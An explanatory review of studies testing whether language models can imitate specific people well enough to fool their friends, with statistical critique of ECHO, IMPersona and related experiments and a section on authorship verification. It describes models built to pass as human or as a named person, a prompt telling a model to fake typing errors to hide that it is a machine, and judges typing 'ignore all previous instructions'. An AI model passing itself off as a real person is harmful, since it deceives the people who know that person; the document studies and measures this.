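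Unpublished messages are safer still, because developers couldn't have collected them from the web. The private messages in Guo and colleagues' study are unpublished, unless a friend has posted some of them. Researchers can also ask people new questions, as Ng and colleagues did, and keep the answers offline until they have tested the models. A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its training ended, even if its training data included other text about the person.

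## Can a chatbot's written answers fool people who know the person?

Ng and colleagues adapted their 2024 test, ECHO, from the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a person from a machine. ECHO's judges are acquaintances of the person being imitated. Knowing that person changes the judges' task, and readers who confuse the two tasks can easily misread ECHO's results.

### Is this a human, or is this my friend?

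Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. In the standard version, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners at once, one a person and one a machine, and then says which is the person. If judges choose the machine about half the time, they can't tell the two apart, and the machine passes.

Language models can now pass as human, at least in short conversations. Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a result they first released in 2025. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt described an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With a prompt that told it little more than to convince the judge it was human, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. ELIZA, a rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so the judges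 were not just guessing. In a later run with 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% with the same persona. Judges also struggled in a Finnish version with 36 games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that their final verdicts were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% of the time and otherwise undecided.

The judges most often cited linguistic style as their reason, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, followed by how the conversation flowed. Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making human-like mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge.

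The judges in these games couldn't have said whether GPT-4.5 imitated its persona well, because the shy young person in the prompt was not a specific person. Suppose Margaret Ellis's sister reads two answers about what Margaret would do with a free afternoon, one mentioning the allotment and the other a massage. Both may sound human, and a stranger could only guess which one fits Margaret, but her sister knows that Margaret can't bear to be touched by strangers. The allotment answer may also be true to Margaret but still read like a chatbot's, with tidy reasons and a cheerful closing line.

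Strangers and friends seem to judge differently. In a small comparison by Guo and colleagues, five strangers picked some simulated replies at least as often as the volunteer's real ones, whereas seven acquaintances picked the real ones most often. Belonging to the same group as the person helps judges less. Students in Jones and Bergen's study could quiz one another about campus lunch spots, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69% of the time, compared with 76% for judges recruited online.

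Turing's original game was in one way closer to the friend's task. *Who are you?* recounts that a man tried to pass as a woman, and Turing asked whether a machine in the man's place would fool the judge as often. The game therefore compared two impostors, while most modern versions, including ECHO, have only one.

### How ECHO works

ECHO collects all the answers before any judging begins:

1. Each of ten targets filled in a ten-question form about themselves, and the researchers put the answers into the prompts of seven role-playing systems.
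2. GPT-4 wrote questions of ten kinds. Five were general: creativity, ethical dilemmas, logic, philosophy and problem-solving. The others concerned the target's experiences, emotions, expectations of the future, insights and interests, and GPT-4 tailored these to each target's background. The researchers filtered out questions that were too specialised, such as ones about gut microbes.
3. Each target answered five general and five personal questions in writing, and the seven systems answered the same ten questions as that target.
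4. The researchers standardised capital letters and spacing, and corrected misspelled words.
5. At least seven acquaintances of each target read ten pairs of answers. Each pair held the target's own answer and one from a randomly chosen system, and the acquaintance had to pick the human's.

Six of the systems combined one of three prompting methods with either GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo. Role-Play Prompting, or RPP, tells the model who it is and adds a reply in which the model accepts the role. RoleGPT, the prompting method from RoleLLM, supplies a description and sample exchanges. Juliet, a prompt from an earlier Turing test, lists signs that reveal a machine and tells the model to be blunt and make frequent typing errors. The seventh system was a custom chatbot that the researchers made with GPTs, OpenAI's tool for building chatbots from written instructions.

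### What the acquaintances chose

The acquaintances chose the machine's answer 42.8% of the time overall, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the rate for each system and how often the machine's answer was longer.

| System | Acquaintances chose the machine's answer (%) | Machine's answer was longer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RPP, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.5 | 86 |
| RoleGPT, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.4 | 78 |
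| Juliet, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38.2 | 67 |
| RPP, GPT-4-Turbo | 47.1 | 95 |
| RoleGPT, GPT-4-Turbo | 41.8 | 31 |
| Juliet, GPT-4-Turbo | 43.4 | 5 |
| OpenAI's GPTs | 48.2 | 78 |

A rate near 50% means different things in different tests. In ECHO, every choice is between the target and a machine, so 50% would be a tie. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), the study that supplied the Juliet prompt, each judge talked to a single partner and said whether it was human. The best GPT-4 system passed in 49.7% of those games, about 16 points short of real people, who passed in only 66%.

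Ng and colleagues conclude that GPTs gave the best imitations and that GPT-4-Turbo was better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither conclusion is safe. They mention more than 800 responses but don't say how many judgements each rate rests on. If 800 judgements were spread evenly over the seven systems, each system would have about 114, and the usual 95% margin would be

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n] ≈ 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 114) ≈ 0.09

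or about nine points either way. The figure of 800 may be a count of answers instead, since ten targets and seven systems answering ten questions each would produce exactly 800. The published percentages would need at least about 1,000 judgements, but that only narrows the margin to about eight points.

On this calculation, the rate for GPTs could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 57%. With 800 judgements, the margin of error on the difference between two systems is about 13 points, which is more than the gap of less than 11 points between the best and worst systems. Averaged over the three prompting methods, GPT-4-Turbo leads GPT-3.5-Turbo by 4.4 points, with a margin of about seven, and RoleGPT did slightly worse with GPT-4-Turbo than with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the more detailed results are hardly evidence. For example, RoleGPT with GPT-4-Turbo scored 83.3% on questions about personal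 experiences, which might mean that it won five pairs out of six.

The calculation also assumes that the judgements were independent, which they weren't. Each acquaintance made ten of them, and everyone judging the same target read the same ten real answers. If one target has an unmistakable writing style, all of that person's friends will do well, so the true margins are probably wider. The overall result is more reliable, since 42.8% is about seven points below chance and the margin on 800 judgements is three to four points. The acquaintances could probably do slightly better than guessing.

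The kind of question may have mattered more than the system. Acquaintances chose the machine's answer an average of 46.6% of the time on personal questions and 39.0% on general ones, a gap just outside the margin of error. Every personal category had a higher rate than every general one. The rates ranged from 36.7% on philosophical questions to 49.4% on questions about the future, though comparing the lowest and highest of ten rates exaggerates the difference.

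The systems may have fooled friends more easily on personal questions than on philosophical ones because GPT-4 had tailored the personal questions to the target's background, and the systems had background information in their prompts. If Margaret had written that she hoped to open a nursery, a system could mention it when asked about her future. Her answer to a philosophical puzzle depends on how she reasons, and a short form reveals much less about that. Ng and colleagues suggest instead that the models lacked the creative thinking that philosophical questions demand. The models may also have given themselves away as machines by writing miniature essays about free will.

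### When is a high score a failure?

The ECHO paper defines the success rate as the share of pairs in which a judge chose the machine's answer, but then gives 90% as an example of a model failing to simulate a person convincingly. This is confusing, because a 90% rate would mean that friends mistook the machine's answer for the person's nine times out of ten, which would be a very successful deception.

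The remark makes sense only if the goal is to make the two answers indistinguishable. Judges who choose the machine 90% of the time can tell the answers apart very well, but they mislabel them. If the answers are meant to be indistinguishable, 50% is ideal, and GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test is worse than the 56% that Llama 3.1 405B achieved with the same persona. If the goal is to deceive, 73% is better. Jones and Bergen defend their result by pointing out that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine can seem more human than most of them without being an outlier.

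That defence doesn't apply to imitating one person, because there is only one Margaret. If her friends consistently prefer an imitated answer to her own, the two must differ in some way they can detect. The imitation may fit their idea of Margaret better than what she happened to write that day, much as viewers rated imitated politicians as more authentic than the real ones. Scores of 10% and 90% therefore both indicate poor fidelity. A score of 50% doesn't prove that the imitation is good, since judges who paid no attention would also produce it.

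### What fixed questions and corrected spelling take away

Ng and colleagues fixed the questions in advance because a judge in a live chat could identify a machine by asking something like the current time, which would not test how well it imitated the target. Results from Jones and Bergen's games support this concern. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, and neither tactic requires knowing anything about the person at the other end.

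Fixed questions also prevent a friend from asking about a shared holiday, following up on an odd answer or making a joke that only the target would get. An experiment with strangers gives a rough idea of how much accuracy judges lose when they can't take part in the conversation. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 students transcripts of earlier Turing tests. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who had held the conversations. But the live judges had come from social media, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

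Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) repeated the experiment in *Judging the Judges*, drawing both groups from the same pool of students. The readers were right 60% of the time and the live judges 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent advantage of taking part had disappeared. The live judges may have gained little from asking their own questions because they didn't know which ones would expose a machine.

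This is only partly reassuring about ECHO. The readers of the transcripts still benefited from questions that a live judge had chosen, often in response to something suspicious, whereas GPT-4 wrote ECHO's questions before the answers existed. Acquaintances could also use a live conversation much better than strangers, because they can ask about a shared past, so losing it probably matters more when the judges know the person. *IMPersona* (2025) and *Who are you?* both use live chat.

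ECHO's spelling corrections had a similarly mixed effect, because they removed two kinds of evidence at once. Typing errors generally suggest a human author, so a friend who relied on them would be detecting a person without recognising Margaret. But some errors are personal, and if Margaret always writes "definately", that word identifies her better than her opinions about free will. Standardising capitals would likewise hide the habit of someone who never uses them.

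The researchers also undid part of the Juliet system when they corrected misspelled words before anyone saw the answers. The Juliet prompt has several sentences about typing errors and explains that their absence is a crucial way people detect machines. Juliet's scores of 38.2% and 43.4% are therefore weak evidence of how well the prompt would work in ordinary messages.

More recent evidence suggests typing errors have become more important clues. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) used pairs much like ECHO's, each with a human and a machine answer to the same question about a short story. GPT-4's answers had stood out mainly because they were longer than people's. GPT-5's were about the same length, and the clearest remaining signs were denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many of the human judges still paid attention to length.

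### Did the acquaintances recognise their friend?

Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model, without any information about the writers, to pick the human's answer from features such as length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. It was right about 98% of the time against GPT-4 and 92% against GPT-5.

This complicates ECHO's result, because an acquaintance could in principle have done the same. ECHO's judges were supposed to consider tone and thought process, but their task was to pick the answer a human had written. A judge who noticed a suspiciously orderly paragraph could choose the other answer without thinking about the target. Judges chose correctly 57.2% of the time, but they may often have done so by recognising machine writing and only rarely by recognising their friend.

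The same uncertainty affects the best score. The researchers told their custom GPT to answer in paragraphs instead of bullet points, avoid technical terms and keep to roughly 40 to 60 words, which they gave as the average length of a human answer. If GPTs did fool more acquaintances, its answers may have sounded less like a chatbot's without sounding any more like Margaret's. But length alone can't explain the results. The table shows RPP with GPT-4-Turbo gave the longer answer in 95% of pairs and still had the second-highest score.

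A control group of strangers would help. If they also chose correctly 57% of the time, the acquaintances' knowledge of the targets would have added nothing detectable. Ng and colleagues suggest a related group, people who don't know the target but have read about their background.

A better control would change the impostor instead of the judge. Researchers could pair Margaret's answer with one written by another woman of her age and town. Or they could pair two machine answers, one based on Margaret's profile and the other on her neighbour's, and ask her friends which is meant to be her. In either case, being good at spotting chatbots wouldn't help, so her friends could score above chance only by knowing Margaret, or at least facts about her.

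### Can a model stand in for the friends?

Testing with acquaintances is laborious, since even ten targets required at least 70 willing acquaintances. Ng and colleagues therefore tried three models as judges. Each model read the target's background information and ten pairs of answers. The prompt told it to pick the human's answers in one condition and the machine's in the other.

When asked to find the human's answer, GPT-4 chose the machine's answer 91.4% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 96.5%. The separate figures for GPT-4 average only 87.1%, but one of them, 63.7%, may be a misprint for 93.7%, which would explain the difference. Gemini 1.0 Pro's choices were close to chance.

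In the opposite task, where the judge has to pick out the machine's answer, GPT-4 was right in 72.1% of pairs and wrong in the other 27.9%. GPT-4-Turbo found the machine's answer only about 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The paper reports GPT-4's 27.9% as a "success rate" without spelling out whose success it is, but a control in the same tables shows that the rate counts the judge's mistakes in both tasks. The control is a mechanical rule that always picks the longer answer, and it scores 62.9% in the first task and 37.1% in the second. The rule picks the same answers both times, and 62.9% of them are the machine's. Those picks are correct in the second task, so the remaining 37.1% must be the rule's mistakes.

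Ng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT models have a clearer concept of machine-written text than of human-written text. But GPT-4 chose the machine's answer in most pairs whichever answer the prompt asked for, so it did poorly when asked for the human's answer and fairly well when asked for the machine's. A simpler explanation for its results is a bias toward one kind of text, which could produce much the same scores without any understanding of either category.

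Zhao and colleagues found the same reversal in their own experiment. They measured how well judges told the answers apart on a scale where 0 means guessing and a negative value means being systematically wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.79 when it looked for the machine's answer and −1.11 when it looked for the human's. It took a longer answer as a sign of a machine in the first case and of a human in the second. Length can't fully explain GPT-4's choices in ECHO, though. Juliet with GPT-4-Turbo gave the longer answer in only 5% of pairs, and GPT-4 still picked Juliet's answer as the human's 91.3% of the time.

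Newer models no longer have this fault. GPT-5 scored 2.09 and 2.01 on the two tasks, while people scored 0.77 and 0.27 on the same answers. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games, each pair with one human and one machine. GPT-4 was right 48% of the time, GPT-5.5 76% and Claude Opus 4.6 78%. The people who had held the conversations were right in 55% of those pairs.

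These averages include a large drop in accuracy when the machine had a persona, as any system that imitates Margaret would. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona but only 59% when it played the slangy young introvert, and GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the statistics of the text, was right in 89% of all pairs and held up against the persona. It would be useful for detecting whether a machine wrote Margaret's answer, but it can't assess whether the answer sounds like her.

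## Do models given years of private messages pass as their author?

The chatbots in ECHO had only a ten-question form about each target. Most people's phones hold a much fuller record of them, in years of messages to friends and relatives. Three studies have built imitations from such messages and asked people who know the target to judge them.

### Twelve targets and three-minute chats

*IMPersona* is the largest of the three studies, with 12 targets and 114 judges, all of whom knew the target they were judging. In each round, a judge exchanged text messages for three minutes with either the target or a model playing the target. The judge then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and learned which it was before the next round. The researchers timed the models' replies to match the target's typing speed.

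Each chat began with one of 120 topics. Some were general, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and mainly tested how the partner wrote. Others were personal, such as a favourite holiday, and required knowledge of the target's life.

GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked from a prompt that included a sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 of the target's replies, on 4,000, or on a full set that averaged 13,000 and went back as far as 2015. Most of the systems also had a layered memory of the target's life:

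1. A language model summarised the target's old conversations as short, dated notes.
2. It combined related notes into broader memories, and those into general statements such as "competitive quiz bowl participation".
3. During a chat, another model read the general statements, opened the ones that seemed relevant, and passed up to seven memories to the model playing the target.

The table shows how often judges took each partner for the real person, and the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the two kinds of topic.

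| Partner | Pass rate (%) | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt and memory | 5.4 | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompt and memory | 12.5 | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt and memory | 25.0 | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 replies, memory | 25.4 | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 replies, memory | 35.1 | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, full set, no memory | 42.1 | 3.48 | 3.50 |
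| Llama, full set, simple retrieval | 40.8 | 2.97 | 3.94 |
| Llama, full set, memory | 44.4 | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5 | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Fine-tuning made a large difference. Fine-tuned on only 500 replies, the small Llama did as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with the full set it scored 19 points higher than Claude. It is much less clear that the memory helped. Llama's pass rate was 44.4% with it and 42.1% without it, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points.

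### Why 70.5% is the comparison

Unlike ECHO's judges, these judges had only one partner at a time, so the pass rate depended on how suspicious they were, and a rate of 50% would not mean that a model had tied with real people. A judge who called every partner a machine would give both the models and the real people a pass rate of 0%. The models' rates can therefore be interpreted only by comparing them with the rate for real people.

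These judges had good reason to be suspicious, because only 285 of about 1,000 chats were with the real person. Judges who learned the answer after every round could work out that most partners were machines. In 84 of the 285 chats with the real person, judges mistook their own friend or relative for a machine.

An imitation that judges couldn't distinguish from the target would have passed about 70.5% of the time. The best model fell 26 points short of that, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The true margin of error is probably somewhat wider because each judge took part in several chats, but the shortfall is too large to be due to chance.

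For the same reason, the 44.4% isn't comparable to the 56% that Llama 3.1 405B achieved in a general Turing test, although the paper compares them. Judges in that test chose between two partners.

### What gave the models away

GPT-4o and o1 wrote replies that were too polished for a chat between friends. Claude was better at copying abbreviations and emoji but was far too enthusiastic. In one published chat, it used "ngl", "tbh" and "LMAO" while discussing a missed Christmas party, and the judge rejected it because the friend was never that excitable.

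The fine-tuned models had a different fault. They changed the subject or reversed an opinion in the middle of a conversation. The researchers suggest that this comes from the training data, because people's messages often respond to something outside the chat, such as a bus arriving or a goal on television. A model trained on those messages learns to change the subject suddenly, but in the experiment no outside event explains the change.

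Questions about the present, such as what happened in the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the friend was at that moment, exposed the models most reliably. Well-known tricks for confusing chatbots worked less well, and asking "Are you AI?" didn't work. But judges didn't need to know their friend to ask about the Super Bowl, so a model that failed to answer may still have sounded exactly like the friend. A current chatbot with web search could answer that question, though it would still have to make up where the friend was.

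Questions about the past did not always expose the models. When a judge asked about a first expensive purchase, the fine-tuned Llama without a memory said it had bought a 4K camera and later sold it. The judge replied, "I had no idea you did that", and asked what the friend used to photograph. The model said it had mostly photographed friends and that it was "all behind me now tbh". The judge didn't remember any interest in photography but still gave the model 6 out of 7. In another chat, Llama claimed to have skipped an "insane" number of classes, then said it had skipped none, and scored 7. These are selected examples, but they show that acquaintances can miss an invention because few people know everything their friends have bought, and real friends contradict themselves too.

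The judges' accuracy depended less on how close they were to the target than on how often the two texted. Only texting frequency and experience with AI significantly predicted a judge's accuracy, and even siblings struggled if they rarely texted. Margaret Ellis's sister may talk to her on the phone every Sunday and know what she would say about almost anything, but still be a poor judge of her messages if they rarely text. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties, so they probably knew more than most people about how chatbots write.

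### The same replies, judged by friends and by strangers

Guo and colleagues included the control group of strangers that ECHO lacked. Their *Individual Turing Test* used ten years of one volunteer's messages. The volunteer answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat ("What news did you see recently?") and half about opinions. Five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, answered the same questions.

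The judges read all six replies to a question in random order and ranked them by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. The other five were strangers who received a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographic details.

The friends ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any of the imitations, and clearly preferred it to the best imitation in a direct comparison (p = 0.006). The strangers preferred one of the imitations to the real replies by a wide margin (p < 0.0000001). These p-values overstate the certainty because they were calculated as if every ranking were independent, when a handful of people made all of them. The reversal is still striking because both groups judged the same replies.

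The strangers preferred the imitation from a system that looked up the volunteer's past messages but had not been fine-tuned, so it kept much of the ordinary chatbot's manner. When asked about big cities and small towns, it leaned toward big cities for their opportunities, then added that it sometimes wanted to slow down in a quiet small town. The volunteer had answered "Big cities" and given a reason. A stranger with only a profile to go on may well find the fuller, more balanced reply more convincing, much as television viewers preferred imitated politicians to real ones.

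The most natural explanation for the friends' better judgement is that they knew the volunteer. But friends also often share slang, and they may be used to blunt replies from everyone in their circle. Another control would be to ask friends of a different person, of the same age and background, to judge the volunteer's replies. One group had seven judges and the other had five, so a few unusual people could also have affected the result.

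### Style from fine-tuning, opinions from retrieval

Fine-tuning helped these imitations mainly with style and retrieval mainly with opinions, plausibly because a person's style appears in far more messages than any one opinion does. Every message gives some evidence of how long the person's messages are, how they punctuate and whether they use emoji. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of messages adjusts the model a little each time, and these adjustments add up. An opinion about a film may appear in only three messages, which hardly change the model's weights, but a retrieval system can find those messages and put them in the prompt for the model to read.

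The friends ranked fine-tuning with retrieval above either method alone more often than not. The combination beat retrieval alone in 69% of direct comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. Fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone in 61% of comparisons.

The automatic measures of word overlap that Guo and colleagues also cite as support are weaker evidence than they appear. One is recall, the share of the real reply's words that also appear in the imitation. The two systems that looked up past messages without fine-tuning had recall of 0.29 and 0.36, compared with 0.21 for fine-tuning alone. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that retrieval grounds replies in the volunteer's history. But a longer reply will usually include more of the real reply's words just because it has more words, and the systems without fine-tuning wrote the longer replies in the published examples. If retrieval improved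 recall by supplying the right facts, it should also have done so for the fine-tuned model, but adding it there lowered recall to 0.17 or less.

The ratings in *IMPersona* follow the same pattern as the friends' rankings. Giving the fully fine-tuned Llama a memory raised its rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 and lowered its rating on general topics from 3.48 to 3.19. The researchers noticed that the model sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong. Both changes in rating are within the margin of error, so the division between style and opinions is still a hypothesis. Two studies with different targets and judges give it some support.

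Guo and colleagues gave their best system a growing share of the archive, starting with the most recent year. Its scores on word-overlap measures rose until it had about eight years of messages, then levelled off or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that very old messages no longer reflect how the volunteer talks.

### Choosing between the friend and an impostor

*Who are you?* describes the *Personal Imitation Game*, in which a judge chats with two players at once, the target and an impostor. The judge knows the target's name and that one of the players is pretending. As in Turing's original game, the impostor can be a person or a machine.

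The researchers began with people only. Ten groups of three friends played three rounds each, taking turns as judge, target and impostor. Each round lasted up to ten minutes and gave the players a problem to solve together, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the problem, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday?" would have exposed the impostor immediately. The judge and target won $5 each if the judge chose correctly, and otherwise the impostor won $10.

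Judges found the target in 17 of the 30 rounds, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from guessing, though on average they put their chance of being right at 80%. These rounds included no chatbot, and the judges still could not reliably recognise their friends. When judges in other tests fail to tell a model from a friend, that may not show that the model imitates the friend well.

The effect of closeness is also unclear. The closest group found the target in none of its three rounds, while two other close groups found it in all three. Random guessing would produce about two or three such results among the ten groups, because each group would have a one-in-four chance of being right in every round or in none. Closeness could also produce both extremes, since close friends might be better at both recognising and imitating each other.

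In interviews, most groups said they had relied on word choice, small typing habits such as capitals and emoji, how organised or responsible the person seemed, and how outgoing they seemed. Players rarely mentioned values and preferences, although these are a large part of what a faithful imitation should reproduce. The game may explain this, because people's plans for rescuing an elephant reveal little about their politics.

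### An author against his own imitation

The researchers then built an imitation of their lead author from 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. He had written about 39% of the messages. For each reply, a search system found the 50 passages of old messages most similar to the current conversation and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers had not fine-tuned. The prompt also included a 2,400-word autobiography, his personality test results and a list of his writing habits.

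Twenty of his friends took part in pairs, without knowing that an AI was involved. All were men, and they had known him for between two and 13 years. Each pair played three rounds:

1. The AI took the author's place as the target, one friend tried to imitate the author, and the other friend judged. The judge chose the AI in 7 of 10 games.
2. All three players were human, which helped to hide the experiment. The author was the judge and found the target in 5 of 10 games.
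3. Each friend separately judged the author against the AI. The friends chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

None of these results is distinguishable from guessing. When asked afterwards, six of the 20 said they had suspected that a player might be an AI. The other 14 apparently took the system for a person, although some of them thought it was someone other than the person it was imitating.

The AI's clearest fault was exaggerating the author's real habits. It used his favourite emoji too often and in the same order, and it said "Yo bruh" three times in messages with the same structure. It also got the timing of one habit wrong, writing "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation when he usually saves it for the end.

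Prompting may make this kind of exaggeration likely. A list of Margaret Ellis's habits might include signing off with "toodle-pip" but omit that she does so only once a month, and only to her sister. A model that treats the list as a set of instructions will then use the phrase far too often. Fine-tuning should partly correct this, because training on her messages lowers the probability of "toodle-pip" where she didn't write it. The researchers didn't try fine-tuning, so this is a guess.

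The author's friends also noticed missing behaviour. One said he would have been more proactive. Another had called the other player incompetent and expected the author to push back. The AI also tended to answer everything at once in a closing summary, and it rarely drew on the author's biography, even when that would have been natural. During one game, the judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange and didn't respond.

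The prompt probably caused some of this. It told the model to stay on topic, which would discourage arguments and reminiscences, and warned that a single incorrect detail could ruin the imitation. It also told the model not to repeat itself, but this had little effect.

The author's manner also depended on whom he was writing to. An early version that used only his WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only his Tinder messages flirted aggressively. The final system searched all six platforms together, so a friend could in principle receive a reply based partly on how he talks to his mother. A faithful imitation has to match the way the author writes to the person judging it.

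### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The comparisons with the author and with his friends measure different things. An imitation beats a friend's impression, or the author himself, if judges choose it over that opponent more than half the time. It is indistinguishable from the author if judges choose each about half the time, over enough rounds to rule out a sizeable difference.

Suppose judges choose a system over a friend in 70% of rounds but over the real person in only 35%. The system then imitates the person better than the friend does, but people can still tell it from the original. If judges chose it over the real person in 70% of rounds, it would beat him but still be distinguishable from him, as with a very high score in ECHO.

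The 70% and 35% in this example are the system's actual results, but the samples are too small to establish even the first claim. The 95% interval for the system's win rate is 40% to 89% against the friends and 18% to 57% against the author. The second range includes both a tie and a heavy defeat, so failing to find a difference in 20 rounds is not evidence that the system and the author were indistinguishable. If the author's true win rate is 65%, an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a tie would require about 85 rounds. Showing that the rate is within ten points of a tie would take about 100 rounds, even if the judges split evenly.

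In the earlier game without AI, human impostors fooled the judge in 13 of 30 rounds, or 43%, when they faced the real target. The AI did so 35% of the time against the author. By the raw numbers, the AI was better than friends when competing directly with them, but worse than friends against the real person. A system can do both, so one result implies little about the other. The people and targets were different in the two games, however, and chance could account for all of these differences.

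The order of the rounds adds to the uncertainty. The AI always played the target in the first round and the impostor in the last, by which time every judge had seen its messages and half had spent a round imitating the author. In the last round, the author also had to keep up two conversations at once, while each copy of the AI had only one. That may have made him slower or terser than usual and given the AI an advantage.

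### Comparing the three designs

| | *IMPersona* | Guo and colleagues | *Who are you?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People imitated by AI | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Data for each | About 13,000 replies in the full set | 72,652 messages | 434,085 messages |
| Best or only system | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning and memory | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning and memory | Gemini 1.5 Pro, retrieval and profile |
| Judges | 114 acquaintances | 7 friends, 5 strangers | 20 friends |
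| What a judge sees | A three-minute chat with one partner | Six written replies to each question | A chat of up to ten minutes with two players |
| Can judges ask about a shared past? | Yes | No | Only if it fits the topic |
| Result if judges can't tell | Model passes as often as the real person | Real reply comes first about one time in six | Judges choose the author half the time |
| Actual result | 44.4%, against 70.5% for the real person | Friends put real replies first most often | Judges chose the author in 13 of 20 games |

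The numbers in the last row use different scales. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a common measure for tests in which a judge has two options:

advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

The advantage is 0 when judges are right half the time and 1 when they are always right or always wrong. The pass rates published in *IMPersona* imply that a judge who met the best model and the real person equally often would have been right about 63% of the time, an advantage of 0.26. The advantage was 0.30 for the author's friends judging his AI and 0.14 for the acquaintances in ECHO.

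These figures are close enough to suggest that acquaintances can usually detect an imitation, but not easily. They don't show which imitation was best. ECHO's judges worked from corrected spelling and fixed questions, which may explain their lower score. Small samples also inflate the measure, because judges who guess are rarely right exactly half the time. Over 20 rounds, guessing gives an average advantage of 0.18, so the 0.30 is much less reliable than the 0.26.

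*IMPersona* has the most judges and targets, and its rate for real people provides a baseline for interpreting the result, but its judges were trying to spot a machine. The study in which the author's friends tried to pick him out is closer to a test of fidelity. The *Individual Turing Test* gives the best evidence that knowing the target matters, because friends and strangers judged the same replies.

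All the tests were short. Brunet argues that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse in effect measure different things when they judge an imitation, and that ten exchanges spread over six months test something different from thousands in a week. Over months, a friend would expect news, changed plans and references to earlier conversations. No judge in these studies talked to a model for long enough to notice that nothing new was happening to the person it imitated.

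### What newer models might change

All three studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. A search found no test in which acquaintances judged a frontier model from 2026, though one may exist.

The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who tested newer models on messages from Telegram channels, with about 30 earlier turns for each user. When asked to pick the user's real reply from four options, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 41% of the time, GPT-5-Chat 77% and Claude Sonnet 4 84%. When the models wrote replies themselves, a model judge rated how similar they were to the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 1.53, GPT-5-Chat 1.63 and Claude Sonnet 4 1.67.

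The newer models were much better at choosing the right reply but hardly better at writing one. Part of the improvement in choosing may have little to do with the user, because GPT-5 helped write the wrong options and a model could have found the real reply by noticing which one sounded human. The low writing scores are also hard to interpret, because a person could have answered many of the messages in several ways, and a friend might accept a reply that looks nothing like what the user wrote.

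In the three studies with acquaintances, researchers fine-tuned only small models and relied on prompts alone for the larger ones. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on novelists' complete works reversed expert readers' preference for human imitators. A large model fine-tuned on someone's messages, with retrieval for facts and opinions, might convince that person's friends considerably more often than any system friends have judged so far.

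## Can a model copy an ordinary person's writing style?

Researchers who want to check thousands of imitations use programs that compare writing styles, because friends are slow to judge them and hard to find. Many of these programs come from forensic linguistics, where experts sometimes have to work out whether a suspect wrote something in another person's name. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists still recognised the impersonation because his semicolons had a different grammatical function from hers.

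A model that imitates Margaret Ellis can fail in the same way. Five of her emails are enough to show that she likes dashes, but perhaps not where she puts them.

### Four ways to measure style

Authorship attribution means identifying which person on a fixed list wrote a text. A program learns from samples by, say, 100 bloggers and then ranks them as possible authors of a new text. An imitation of one of the bloggers succeeds if the program ranks that blogger first or, in a looser version, in the top five. A random ranking would put that blogger in the top five 5% of the time.

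Authorship verification asks whether one person wrote both of two texts. Some verifiers turn each text into an embedding, having learned from many authors to give texts by the same person similar embeddings. They then compare the two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. If it is above a chosen threshold, the program labels the two texts as written by the same person.

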